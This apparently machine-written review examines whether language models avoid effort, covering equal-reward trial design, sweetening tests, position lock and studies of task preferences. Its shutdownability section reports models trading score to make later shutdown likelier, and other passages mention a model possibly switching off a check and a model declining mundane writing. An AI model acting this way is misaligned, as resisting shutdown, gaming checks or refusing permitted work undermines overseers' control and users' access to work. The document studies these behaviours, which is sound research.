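When there were more errors to fix, the model gave up sooner, usually without trying. It didn't detectably cheat more often, for example by switching off the check, but the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 19 percentage points.

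The model ran the checking program and received the full list of errors, so it had good reason to accept the count. It did not check how much work the count implied. The experimenters describe its response as a reflex triggered by a large number. The count turned out to be a fair guide to the work, since repairs took roughly one line per error, but the model could not have known that in advance.

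The results don't establish that giving up early was a reflex. A program with 258 errors takes more work to repair and offers more chances to fail, so an agent that weighed both might also give up early. The model produced no record of its reasoning that could help decide between the two explanations. A further test with 258 errors fits either one. The model began a repair and checked its progress in 1 of 100 runs when the prompt offered credit only for a complete repair, and in 41 of 100 when the prompt offered credit for each error fixed. Partial credit makes even an unfinished repair worthwhile, so an agent that doubted it could finish would still have a good reason to start.

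Still, the experiment gives a reason to be careful about describing effort with a number. An agent that avoids a "20-step" option may be reacting to the size of the number without having estimated the work. The experimenter can test this by keeping the work the same and changing the description. For example, one command might check 200 files as easily as 5. If the agent still avoids the option labelled "200 files" after using the command several times, the label is affecting its choice independently of the work.

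### Measuring beliefs and making the work real

The most direct remedy is to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed with each option and how many steps it expects to take. The experimenter can then calculate the exchange rate from the agent's estimates. It is best to ask before the work begins and in a separate conversation, so that the agent doesn't adjust its answers to justify its choice. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before a task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than ordinary reviews afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. In a further experiment by Barkan and colleagues, several Claude models became more overconfident as they worked through long software repairs.

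Reasoning models may solve a short task in their hidden reasoning before giving an estimate. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero on their single-step tasks. In an equal-reward trial, a model that solves the task before choosing has also already spent some of the effort that the choice is supposed to measure.

Small errors in an agent's estimates can greatly change the exchange rate between effort and risk when the two options' probabilities are close. If an agent reports a gap of 15 percentage points but each probability could be off by 5, the gap it acts on could be anywhere from 5 to 25 points, so the exchange rate could vary fivefold.

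The experimenter should also measure the agent's actual performance by assigning it each option many times, without a choice, and recording its success rate and the number of steps it takes. With 100 runs of each option, a measured gap of 15 points in success rate would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. With 400 runs of each, the margin would be about 4.5 points. The prompt can then state the measured figures, so the information it gives the agent is at least accurate.

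An agent can still disbelieve the stated odds, even when they are true. Experimenters can address this by making the work so simple that the agent nearly always completes it, then deciding success by a random draw with a 95% or 80% chance. Confidence in its own ability then gives the agent no reason to expect better odds than those stated. But real tasks rarely work this way, because extra steps usually raise the chance of success by catching mistakes. It would be sensible to also run a version where success depends on the agent's work, and compare the results.

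Finally, the agent should have to do the work it chooses. Some studies of task choice stop before the work begins, so a model's answer may be only a guess about what it would do. Describing consequences to the model is not an adequate substitute. When *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* told models that their tokens would determine a payoff, such as extra computing power or money for a person, most of the reliable changes in their choices were towards caution. The researchers don't claim that the models believed these payoffs were real, and they warn that choices between gambles may not predict what an agent does in practice.

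Requiring real work affects the agent's first choice only if the agent expects that work. If every trial starts in a fresh conversation, the agent chooses each time without having seen that work follows. The experimenter can instead begin each conversation with a few practice rounds of both options, including some failures, and ask for the agent's estimates again before offering the choice. GPT-4.1's results with the contracts suggest that practice may not correct the agent's beliefs, but comparing the two sets of estimates will show whether they changed.

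## What an even split of choices means

An agent that knows exactly what two options involve may pick each half the time even if it has no exchange rate between effort and success. An experimenter who sees an even split between A (20 steps, 95% success) and B (8 steps, 80%) might treat the pair as the agent's indifference point and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that it gives up 1.25 percentage points of success to save a step.

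An indifferent agent treats the two options as equally good. An agent may instead have what philosophers call a preferential gap, where it ranks neither option above the other but doesn't rank them as equal either. A person torn between a job in a city and a job by the sea might stay torn when the city job offers another $50 a year, even though they would certainly prefer the city job with the extra $50 to the same job without it. Or the agent may not be comparing the options at all. It may answer at random, or it may always choose the first option, which produces an even split if the experimenter puts A first in half of the trials.

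### The sweetening test

The experimenter can distinguish indifference from a preferential gap by making one option slightly better, which philosophers call sweetening. Suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B because it subtracts 1.25 points for each step, which makes both worth 70. Removing one step from A raises its value to 71.25, so the agent should now pick A every time. An agent with a preferential gap still chooses each option some of the time.

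The table shows how often each kind of agent should pick A when A comes first and when it comes second. The last row gives the share for the 19-step version of A.

| Trial | Indifferent | Preferential gap | Always takes the first option | Picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with 20 steps, B with 8 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 100%, 0% | 50%, 50% |
| A with 19 steps, B with 8 | 100%, 100% | 50%, 50% | 100%, 0% | 50%, 50% |
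| A with 20 steps, B with 7 | 0%, 0% | 50%, 50% | 100%, 0% | 50%, 50% |
| A with 19 steps against A with 20 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 0% | 50%, 50% |

The last row is needed because an agent with a preferential gap and an agent that picks at random behave alike in the first three rows. Only the agent with the gap reliably takes the shorter of two options with the same odds. In the other rows, its choices don't have to split exactly 50/50, as long as it keeps choosing both options.

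Real agents can mix these patterns. An indifferent agent might break ties by taking the first option, so in the original pair it would look like an agent that ignores the content. Sweetening distinguishes the two, because the indifferent agent then chooses the better option in both orders. An agent with a preferential gap might also choose by position, and would keep doing so after the sweetening. It would still pass the check in the last row, which an agent that always takes the first option fails.

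The hard case is an indifferent agent whose choices are too noisy for one step to make a visible difference. Suppose it picks the better option only 73% of the time when that option is 10 points ahead. On the S-shaped curve that researchers usually fit to such choices, an advantage of 1.25 points raises the better option's share of choices from 50% to 53%. The experimenter would need about 2,000 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift.

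Larger sweetenings help distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. One way to model a preferential gap is to give the agent a range of exchange rates instead of a single one, and to assume that it chooses reliably only when the same option is better at every rate. With a range from 0.5 to 2 points per step, the agent would split its choices whenever A takes from 16 to 38 steps. The table compares this agent with two that are indifferent at 20 steps.

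| Steps in A | Indifferent, no noise | Indifferent, noisy | Preferential gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 19 | 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 16 | 100% | 62% | 50% |
| 12 | 100% | 73% | 100% |

As A gets shorter, the noisy agent chooses it steadily more often, while the agent with the gap chooses it at a constant rate until that rate jumps. Noise would blur the jump, so the flat stretch is better evidence of a gap. The check with 19 and 20 steps is less decisive here, because an agent might notice a single step when nothing else differs but overlook it when the odds differ too.

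### Agents trained to choose at random

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues try to create preferential gaps so that AI agents won't resist being shut down. An agent merely indifferent between an early and a late shutdown would favour the late one as soon as it had slightly more to gain from it, so they want a gap that persists despite such small improvements. They train agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but not between runs of different lengths. "Length" here means the time before shutdown, not effort, and the reward includes no penalty for extra steps.

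They define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them with some randomness. This suits their purpose, because the agent's behaviour is what matters for shutdown, but it is too coarse for measuring effort. The noisy agent in the table picks a 12-step A 73% of the time, so it lacks a preference by this definition, yet it has an exact exchange rate of 1.25 points per step. Their "lack of preference" covers both indifference and preferential gaps, which they too use sweetening to separate.

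Their agents moved around a small grid collecting coins. In the main example, a run lasted four moves unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The best coin it could collect was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Agents played many runs in the same grid, and a coin worth c earned this reward:

reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, n is how many earlier runs had the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ was 0.9. If the first ten runs were all long, the best coin would be worth 0.59 in another long run and 1.69 in a short one. The agent couldn't observe its earlier runs, so it couldn't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much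 as possible.

Shannon entropy measured how random the agents' choices between two lengths were, from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split). Ten agents trained this way averaged 0.9945, or a split of about 54 to 46. Ten agents trained with an ordinary reward averaged 0.199, or about 97 to 3. The first group collected 90% of the coin value available at the lengths they chose, and the second group collected 94%. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that this score is relative to the length of the run. An agent that split evenly and always took the best coin would score perfectly while averaging 2.5 per run, although it could have had 3 by always pressing the button.

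The split is not quite a successful sweetening test, because dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding in training. The better coin in a long run therefore gave the agents no extra reward. In another experiment, the researchers removed the division and varied one coin's value while keeping the other at 1. Entropy stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so even with a tenfold difference, the less common length made up at least 11% of the choices. But they trained separate agents for each value, whereas a sweetening test changes the offer to a single agent.

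In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, on written versions of the coin problem. Each prompt offered five options in shuffled order. On 1,000 new prompts, the model chose the best long option 436 times, the best short option 564 times, and never chose the three worse options. A version trained with an ordinary reward chose the best long option every time.

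The coin in the long run was worth 1 to 25 more than the coin in the short run, so the prompts were sweetenings of different sizes. Entropy averaged 0.966 per prompt, so the model could have had a fixed choice on at most about 3% of prompts. This is the pattern of a preferential gap in a single model. It is evidence that training can produce such a gap, but not that models ordinarily have one.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* makes the same point with two larger models and more realistic tasks, such as writing a policy memo that would score higher with more time. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave the longer run a probability of 99.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B gave it 78.9%. After training, these probabilities were 48.7% and 50.2%, and both models almost never picked the worse option at either length. No published study appears to have tested whether a language model has a preferential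 gap between saving steps and improving its odds.

### Position lock

The trained models can't have been answering by position, because they would then have picked the worse options too. This check isn't possible in an experiment with only two options, neither of them clearly worse. Researchers usually swap the order in half of the trials and average the results, so that a bias towards one position doesn't favour either option. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) shows that averaging can also conceal the bias.

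Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas without a correct answer, such as a choice between consistency and mercy at work. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times with the options in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Each option was labeled B in half of the runs, so the average showed an even split between them. The researchers call this position lock.

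To detect it, they checked whether a model's most common letter was the same in both orders. It was the same on all 18 dilemmas for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 11 for Opus 4.8 and nine for Claude Sonnet 5. A truly undecided model would repeat its most common letter on about six of the 18 by chance. The results for DeepSeek and Opus are clearly above that level, but Sonnet's is not.

How the researchers ran a model made a large difference. Opus 4.8 repeated its letter on 11 dilemmas through a subscription client, on 7 through the developer's direct interface, and on 4 through that interface with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek repeated its letter on 18 dilemmas without reasoning and on 4 with it. Reasoning also made DeepSeek's choices much more one-sided, raising its score from 0.06 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 (an even split on every dilemma) to 1 (a fixed choice on every dilemma). An experimenter who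 tested DeepSeek only without reasoning would have recorded almost no leanings.

Won and colleagues treat a locked answer as a failure to measure anything about the content. That is probably right for DeepSeek, because its leanings were clear once it could reason. However, a model that read the options and found them equally good could also break the tie by choosing a favourite letter. The dilemmas had no better answer, so they could not rule this out. An equal-reward experiment can, by including pairs such as 19 and 20 steps at the same odds. A model that reads the options and favours fewer steps should pick the shorter one in either position.

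A separate test varied the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 5 across five levels. The model did no reasoning at the two lowest levels and reasoned for 21.8% of its answers at the highest, but its choices barely changed. Its one-sidedness score stayed between 0.925 and 0.961, and at most one dilemma looked locked at any level. Won and colleagues take this as evidence that a small reasoning budget doesn't explain position lock. The evidence is weak because Opus 5 had almost no position lock at the lowest level, which left little for extra effort to remove.

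Pooling can also create an even split where there is no indecision. Opus 5 chose the letter A between 48% and 51% of the time at every effort level, yet on a typical dilemma it gave the same answer about 97% of the time. An equal-reward experiment could produce a similarly misleading split if an agent always picked the longer option in half of the pairs and the shorter one in the rest. The experimenter should therefore report the share of choices for each pair, and for each order in which its options were presented, before averaging.

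### Whether the split is only sampling temperature

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 55% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, this rises to 60%, and at 0 the model always picks A. By the behavioural definition, the same model would lack a preference at one setting and have one at another. A sceptic could conclude that a split in its choices reveals only how the operator configured the software.

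The best reply is that temperature can't explain where the randomness appears. A higher temperature makes every choice more random, including the choice between a good option and a bad one. The trained models split their choices between lengths while giving almost no probability to the worse of two options of the same length. Thornley and colleagues rejected the similar shortcut of turning their grid agents' estimated values into probabilities, because it would have given every bad move some chance of being chosen.

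The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds two pieces of evidence. The researchers read the models' probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so the results don't depend on random draws. They also tested the models on a new kind of problem, in which a model could give up some of its score to make a later shutdown more likely. In one example, a speech would score 4 if shutdown came early (a 60% chance) and 9 if it came late. The model could reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the score would then be one point lower in either case (3 or 8). The average score would still rise from 6 to 6.5.

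After training, the average probability of giving up score to change the shutdown odds fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Added randomness would have moved both figures towards 50%, which would have raised Llama's. Qwen's result is more convincing because the model still favoured changing the odds when doing so improved the score at both lengths. Llama became reluctant even then, so its training may have taught it to avoid that kind of action in general.

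The sceptic is still right that a split belongs to a model at a particular setting, and an experimenter should report the temperature along with the choices. Lowering the temperature can also make the sweetening test more sensitive. If removing one step moves a noisy agent from 50% to 53% at a temperature of 1, it moves the agent from 50% to 78% at 0.1, which takes far fewer trials to detect. An agent with a preferential gap and an exactly even split would stay at 50% at both temperatures. If it leaned slightly to one side, the low temperature would exaggerate that too, so the experimenter has to compare its choices before and after the sweetening.

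This calculation applies only to models that answer immediately. When a model reasons first, temperature also affects the reasoning, so its effect on the final choice is harder to predict. Some models, including Opus 4.8, don't offer a temperature setting. Won and colleagues changed the temperature where they could, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, and those models' choices were just as one-sided as before.

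## Language models choosing between easy and hard tasks

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models avoid work when both the reward and the odds of success are equal. The closest studies had models choose between tasks of different difficulty, with no stated reward for either. In these studies, Claude Opus 4 weakly preferred easier tasks, while newer Claude models tended to choose harder ones.

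### Anthropic's task rankings

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 (a system card is a report that a developer releases alongside a model) describes a test of which tasks Claude Opus 4 preferred. The tasks varied in difficulty (easy, medium or hard), expected impact (positive, neutral or negative), topic and type. The researchers showed the model two tasks at a time and told it to complete whichever it preferred. Some options let it opt out, such as "Do nothing".

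They ranked the tasks with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Each time the model chose between two tasks, the chosen task gained points and the other lost points. Under the usual chess formula, the model should choose a task rated 100 points above the other about 64% of the time.

The model's strongest preference was against harmful tasks, and 87.2% of them rated below the average opt-out. It weakly preferred easier tasks and showed no consistent preference between topics or types.

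Of the tasks with a positive or ambiguous impact, 90% were rated above doing nothing. A model that mainly avoided effort would have rated doing nothing near the top, because it takes less work than any task. The result doesn't rule out some aversion to effort, because people also often choose a dull arithmetic problem over doing nothing, and training to be helpful gives a model a separate reason to do something.

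Anthropic repeated the measurement in its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, using 3,600 tasks, most based on real user requests. Another language model scored each task's difficulty from 0 (a one-word answer) to 10 (research-level work). This time, the models tended to prefer tasks with higher difficulty scores. The correlation was strongest for Mythos Preview and seemed to be stronger in more capable models.

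The models may have changed since Opus 4, but the tasks and the method of judging difficulty also changed. Anthropic interprets the new result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones. Difficulty scores correlated closely with scores for novelty (0.76) and complexity (0.83). In a follow-up, Mythos Preview showed as strong a preference for inventing systems of music, mathematics or ecology as for inventing languages, but a much weaker one when the language task was reduced to writing a simple vocabulary list. More work evidently did not weaken the model's preference for a task when the work was also more novel.

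The difficulty scale is a poor measure of long, dull work. Converting 200 files one at a time takes many steps but would probably score low for difficulty. A model could avoid every job like this and still show a positive correlation between difficulty and preference.

The same card summarises an assessment by Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that studies AI welfare. Eleos found that Mythos Preview reported preferring complex tasks but showed no preference for them in its choices. Eleos tested two intermediate versions of the model, which may explain some of the difference from Anthropic's result.

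Eleos also told the model that the user didn't care whether certain tasks got done. The model then declined many requests for relentlessly positive corporate writing, which it would otherwise produce without protest, but it did not respond this way to other mundane tasks. A model with a general aversion to work should have declined those too, though it might complete most requests out of habit, even when the user says they don't matter.

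### How stable the rankings are

Anthropic checked whether the wording of the question affected Mythos Preview's ranking. In one version, other agents would complete any task the model left. In another, the model only had to state its choice. The rankings from most versions had correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. But when the model was asked to do whichever task seemed most helpful, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with its ordinary preferences. The model's choices therefore reflect more than its judgment of what would help the user.

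An independent follow-up to the Claude 4 test found that the strength of a preference can depend on the form of the answer. It tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten example tasks from the Claude 4 card, plus "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models either replied in free text or filled in a fixed format that forced them to choose. The experimenter then gave each task a rating, using this formula for the probability of choosing task A over task B:

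P(A over B) = exp(a) / [exp(a) + exp(b)]

Here a and b are the ratings of the two tasks. The same tasks were rated better than doing nothing, and the same tasks worse, across both models and both formats, but the size of the ratings sometimes differed substantially.

The follow-up also offered choices between sequences of two tasks. A sequence's rating roughly tracked the sum of its two tasks' ratings, but Haiku rated many single tasks above doing nothing and sequences of those same tasks below it. Perhaps the second task made the sequence too much work. This is only a hint of effort aversion, because Haiku never chose directly between one task and two and didn't carry out any of the tasks.

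### Reported motivation and choices

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, compared models' choices between tasks with the motivation they reported. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate their motivation for 1,305 tasks from 1 to 100. In separate conversations, they showed each model 1,500 random pairs of tasks and told it to choose one and do it. The model named its choice and gave a reason, and the researchers stopped the output just before the answer began. Each pair came in a new conversation, so the models could not learn from earlier trials that they would not have to do the task they chose.

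On average, the chosen task was rated about 12 points higher than the rejected one. The ratings predicted some models' choices better than others'. If a model splits its choices evenly between equally rated tasks, the fitted curves imply that GPT-4o would choose a task rated 10 points higher about 75% of the time, but Llama would do so only 55% of the time.

When the models did the tasks, a language-model judge tended to give higher effort scores to their answers on higher-rated tasks (a correlation of 0.31). Those answers also tended to be slightly longer (0.18). These correlations don't show that motivation made the models work harder, because they compare different tasks. A request for a long program will get a longer answer than a request for a short definition even if the model is equally motivated to do both.

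The motivation ratings also partly measure confidence. Nahum and colleagues had the models rate each task for interest, challenge, value, confidence and fear of doing badly. The first three formed a "want" factor, which correlated at 0.90 with overall motivation, and confidence and lack of fear formed an "able" factor, which correlated with it at 0.80. A model that chooses the task it rates as more motivating may therefore simply be choosing the one it expects to do well.

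The choice of tasks makes it more likely that models rejected some for reasons other than effort. The dataset included 169 tasks that required physical actions and 70 that a model should refuse on legal or ethical grounds. If these groups don't overlap, about a third of random pairs would contain at least one such task. One repetitive task was to count from one to a billion. A model attributed its low motivation to the repetition and the time required, but it also had no chance of finishing.

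### Whether preferred outcomes make models work harder

If a model's choices express something like a desire, we might expect it to work harder to bring about outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and ranked the outcomes by its choices.

The models then entered imaginary writing competitions with essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The researchers told the models that a sponsor would fund a specific outcome if the entry won, such as a project to save 60 giant pandas. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better, and the researchers counted only unanimous verdicts.

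No model wrote reliably better on any of the four tasks when the outcome was one it preferred. A wider gap between the two outcomes made no detectable difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than a prompt that mentioned no outcome.

This result would mean little if the models were already writing as well as they could. The researchers therefore also simply told the models to use the greatest possible care and effort, and the judges preferred these entries on all four tasks. The researchers also tracked 59 features of the texts, such as length and vocabulary. With this instruction, 88.1% of the features moved in the direction the judges favoured, compared with 52.5% with a preferred outcome, which is about what chance would produce.

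The models wrote worse when the prompt said the sponsor would fund something harmful, such as research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups, so they had evidently processed that information.

*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a summary of the experiment, concludes that such choices do not reveal desires of the kind that motivate people. It argues that a desire for an outcome should increase effort when effort can bring it about. The models could have written better and noticed the outcomes, but they did not write better when they preferred the outcome. Without further evidence, their choices between outcomes therefore don't seem to express a desire.

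One commenter on the summary objected that the models didn't believe the sponsor was real, which could justify their choices. The response was that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did affect the writing, and that the models' reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This only partly answers the objection, because training may make a model react to a mention of bioweapons whether or not it believes the story.

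The exhortation also differs from an incentive because it is a request for a better essay than usual, whereas the sponsor's promise leaves the requested standard unchanged. The models' response therefore shows that they can write better when told to, but not that they would raise their own standard to bring about an outcome. A model might prefer one outcome to another and still write to the standard requested.

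The experiment had no human comparison either. Someone who would rather save pandas than cockroaches might write equally good essays for both. Without data from people, it is hard to know how much a genuine preference should improve the writing.

These replies don't show that the models have desires. The experiment is good evidence that how a model ranks imagined outcomes doesn't predict how well it will write to obtain them. It is weaker evidence about choices between tasks, because every model in a given comparison had to do the same task. In an equal-reward trial, the model chooses the amount of work when it picks an option, so the trial doesn't depend on the model deciding to try harder within a task. The experimenter can observe that choice even if the promised reward doesn't affect the quality of the work.

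### Giving up points to avoid a consequence

A preference should also respond to how much is at stake. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested this in *Beyond Mimicry* with a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. They told the model to maximise its points but attached an unwelcome consequence to picking 3, such as deletion, shutdown or a loss of computing capacity. Severity ranged from 0 to 10, and the model answered 50 times at each level. A sixth version instead rewarded picking 2 with free time. The game is related to the equal-reward design, but its options have unequal payoffs.

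With eight models and six kinds of consequence, there were 48 combinations. For each one, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to see whether the level of the consequence affected how often the model picked 3. The effect was statistically significant in 23 combinations (47.9%). They then sorted the combinations by the size and pattern of the change:

| Class | Required size of change (Cohen's d) | Required pattern | Combinations |
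|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Above 0.8 | Smooth, always in one direction | 1 |
| Threshold-based | Above 0.5 | Smooth or sudden, always in one direction | 4 |
| Weak | Above 0.2 | Any | 17 |
| No trade-off | Meets none of the above | Any | 26 |

Cohen's d is the difference between the average shares of choices at levels 0 to 5 and levels 6 to 10, divided by how much the shares vary within each group. The first three classes also require a significant effect. Mikaelson and colleagues count only the adaptive and threshold-based combinations as coherent, which is five of 48, or 10.4%. (The paper's introduction gives 8.3%, but 10.4% matches its counts.) In one of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points until the chance of deletion reached about 50%, then avoided them.

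The 10.4% figure probably understates how many of the patterns were orderly. GPT-4o's share of choices varied by 90 percentage points as the restriction on its capabilities grew more severe, with a switch point of 6.3. The combination still counts as weak because the share reversed direction at least once. But each share comes from only 50 answers, so even an agent that followed GPT-4o's fitted curve exactly would show at least one reversal in more than half of experiments this size.

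The 26 combinations without a trade-off may also be coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 ignored most of the consequences and kept picking 3, as instructed. A model that always follows a clear instruction is consistent, though its choices don't show how it would weigh the consequences if left to decide.

The free-time version is the most relevant to effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never responded to the amount of free time. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did, but their fitted curves imply that with no free time on offer, they would still pick 3 only about 10% and 25% of the time, respectively. Both models therefore fail a dominance check, because 3 is the better option when there is no free time to gain. They seem to have responded more to the mention of free time than to the free time itself.

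### What a promised reward is to a model

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested whether promising money improves a model's performance. They gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Some prompts promised money for good performance, and some told the model to behave like a human participant. Neither the promise nor the role had a detectable effect on accuracy.

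Most of the differences between prompts with and without money were within 10 percentage points, and they went in both directions. Each model did each task only 20 times per condition, so a single comparison has a margin of error of about 25 points. The average difference across all 184 combinations of model and task has a margin of about 2 points. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect in one model, but probably not a general improvement of more than a few points.

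However, accuracy may not have been able to reveal extra effort. Most models were nearly perfect at addition, so they had little room to improve. Zhou and Ackerman turned to writing tasks because even strongly urging models to try harder had not raised their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. Belotti and colleagues did not similarly check whether their models could do better when told to try harder.

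A promise of money can still influence which task a model picks. Nahum and colleagues repeated their choice experiment with an added sentence about one of the two tasks: a promise of $1,000 for completing it, a threat of punishment, or a warning that it was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to that task, which would be about 50% without the added sentence.

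| Model | Money | Punishment | Futility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7 | 43.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 83.7 | 75.6 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0 | 78.6 | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1 | 50.4 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.9 | 62.5 | 2.4 |

The models could not collect or spend the $1,000. They may have treated the promise as a sign of which task the user wanted done, or followed a pattern in human writing of people choosing paid work. Either could influence their choices even if they did not care about the money. When the models did the tasks, the promise of money had mixed effects on their effort and performance. Describing the money as a possible loss led to longer answers and, in all models except Llama, increased effort more than describing it as a gain.

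In an equal-reward trial, the same promise applies to both options, so it can't influence the choice in this way. But if a model fails the dominance check, where both options take equal effort but have different odds of success, promising it more points may not help.

### Making the odds equal

The warning of futility told the model both that it would probably fail and that trying hard was pointless, so it mixed up effort with the odds of success. Ordinary comparisons of easy and hard tasks have a similar problem, because a model is usually more likely to succeed at the easy one. When a commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* pointed to the motivation study, the reply was that a model's liking for a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. The same confusion can affect the human demand selection task and the experiment in which a coding model gave up sooner on programs with more errors.

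Expected success could also explain part of the difference between Anthropic's two results. A more capable model is less likely to fail at hard tasks, so it has less reason to avoid them. But that wouldn't explain why newer models prefer hard tasks. This preference seems to have more to do with novelty or complexity.

When both options involve the same kind of work, they don't differ in novelty, but the longer one is still more likely to fail. Suppose an agent has to convert files, with one step per file and a 99.5% chance of getting each one right. It has a 96.1% chance of completing 8 files without a mistake but only a 90.5% chance of completing 20. Even an agent that doesn't mind extra steps should therefore choose the shorter job. To keep the gap below one percentage point, the chance of an error at each step would have to be below about 0.08%.

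A random draw after the work can correct the remaining gap. To make both jobs earn the reward 90% of the time, experimenters could reward 93.7% of correct 8-file jobs and 99.5% of correct 20-file jobs. These percentages depend on the agent's measured success rates. If those are near 90%, measuring the gap to within one percentage point takes about 7,000 runs of each job.

Even if the prompt gives both jobs a 90% overall chance of success, the agent may think the shorter one is safer and choose it to avoid failure. A further trial can lower the shorter job's overall chance to 88% while leaving the longer job's at 90%. An agent that believes these figures and still chooses the shorter job is accepting a higher risk of failure, so a wish to avoid failure can't explain its choice.

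## Language models spending steps to improve their odds

An agent can often improve its chance of success by running a test, looking up a fact or reading another file before it commits to an answer. Each of these uses tokens and time. Several recent experiments measured how much of this work language models do, but none is a full equal-reward trial. Two of them lowered the models' scores for checking, so the options did not give the same reward on success. In the others, the researchers or the user mostly decided how much effort the model made.

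### Paying for a test or committing now

Suppose an agent has written a program that will earn 100 points if it works. The agent estimates that the program has an 80% chance of working, and a test would raise this to 95% by catching most mistakes. If running the test takes 10% off the reward, testing earns 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 points on average and submitting now earns 80, so the agent should test. If the test takes 20% off, testing earns only 76 points on average and the agent should submit. The two choices are equally good when the test takes off 15.8%.

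An agent that accepts the 20% charge gives up 4 points on average for a success rate 15 percentage points higher. It may dislike failure. It may think the untested program has only a 70% chance of working, which would make testing the better choice. Or it may be risk-averse, because success earns 80 points with the test and 100 without it. An agent whose utility grows with the square root of its points would accept a charge of up to 29%. An equal-reward trial would rule out risk aversion as an explanation.

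In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B three tasks of this kind. In the simplest, one of three boxes held a prize. At each turn, the model could open a box to check it or commit to a box and end the game. Each check multiplied the prize by a discount factor, which varied between games from 0 to 1.

The best policy checks the likeliest box first. The paper's stopping rule is to commit once a box's probability exceeds the discount factor. Committing is always right at that point, because checking first can earn at most the discounted prize. With two boxes left, the rule is exact, since checking one of them reveals where the prize is. With three, it can be better to commit sooner. If the probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20% and each check leaves 65% of the prize, committing at once earns 0.60 of the prize on average, while checking the likeliest box first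 earns 0.65 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.65) = 0.56.

When the prompt gave the probabilities and the model could reason before acting, it followed the best policy in 94 of 100 games. It did so in 23 games without the probabilities, and in 20 when it had them but could not reason. A model that doesn't know the probabilities can't tell which box to check first, so the low score without them doesn't show how it weighs the risk of failure.

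The second task used 1,000 questions about obscure facts. The model could answer from memory or look the answer up first, which reduced the reward to between 10% and 65% of its full value. It answered 22.6% of the questions correctly with no lookups and 57.8% when it looked up every answer. The best rule is to look up the answer when the chance of success with a lookup, multiplied by the share of the reward left, is at least the chance of success without one. For a question with average odds, a lookup is worthwhile if it leaves more than 39% of the reward.

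| Condition | Questions looked up | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Reasoning, with an estimate of its odds | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The estimates came from the model's stated confidence, which the researchers corrected using its record on other questions. Given these estimates, the model looked things up about as often as before, but its decisions about when to look things up followed the best rule much more closely. Its average reward rose by only 0.010, which could be partly chance. An experimenter who recorded only the overall rate of lookups would have missed most of the change.

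In the third task, the model had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could run a test that revealed one feature of the format, such as the character separating the columns, or run its program and see whether it worked. Either action reduced the reward, by an amount that varied. At the middle of the range, each test cut the remaining reward by 25%, so three tests left 42% of the original. Without further training, the model averaged 2.67 tests per file. When Ding and colleagues gave it estimates of the likely format based on the file's name, it averaged 2.51, and it tested first more often when running the program took away more of the reward.

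When a version was trained by reinforcement learning without these estimates, it tested before its first run on every file, regardless of the relative penalties. Such an agent has no switch point within the range of penalties tested, so its choices give only a bound on the exchange rate.

### How much information agents buy

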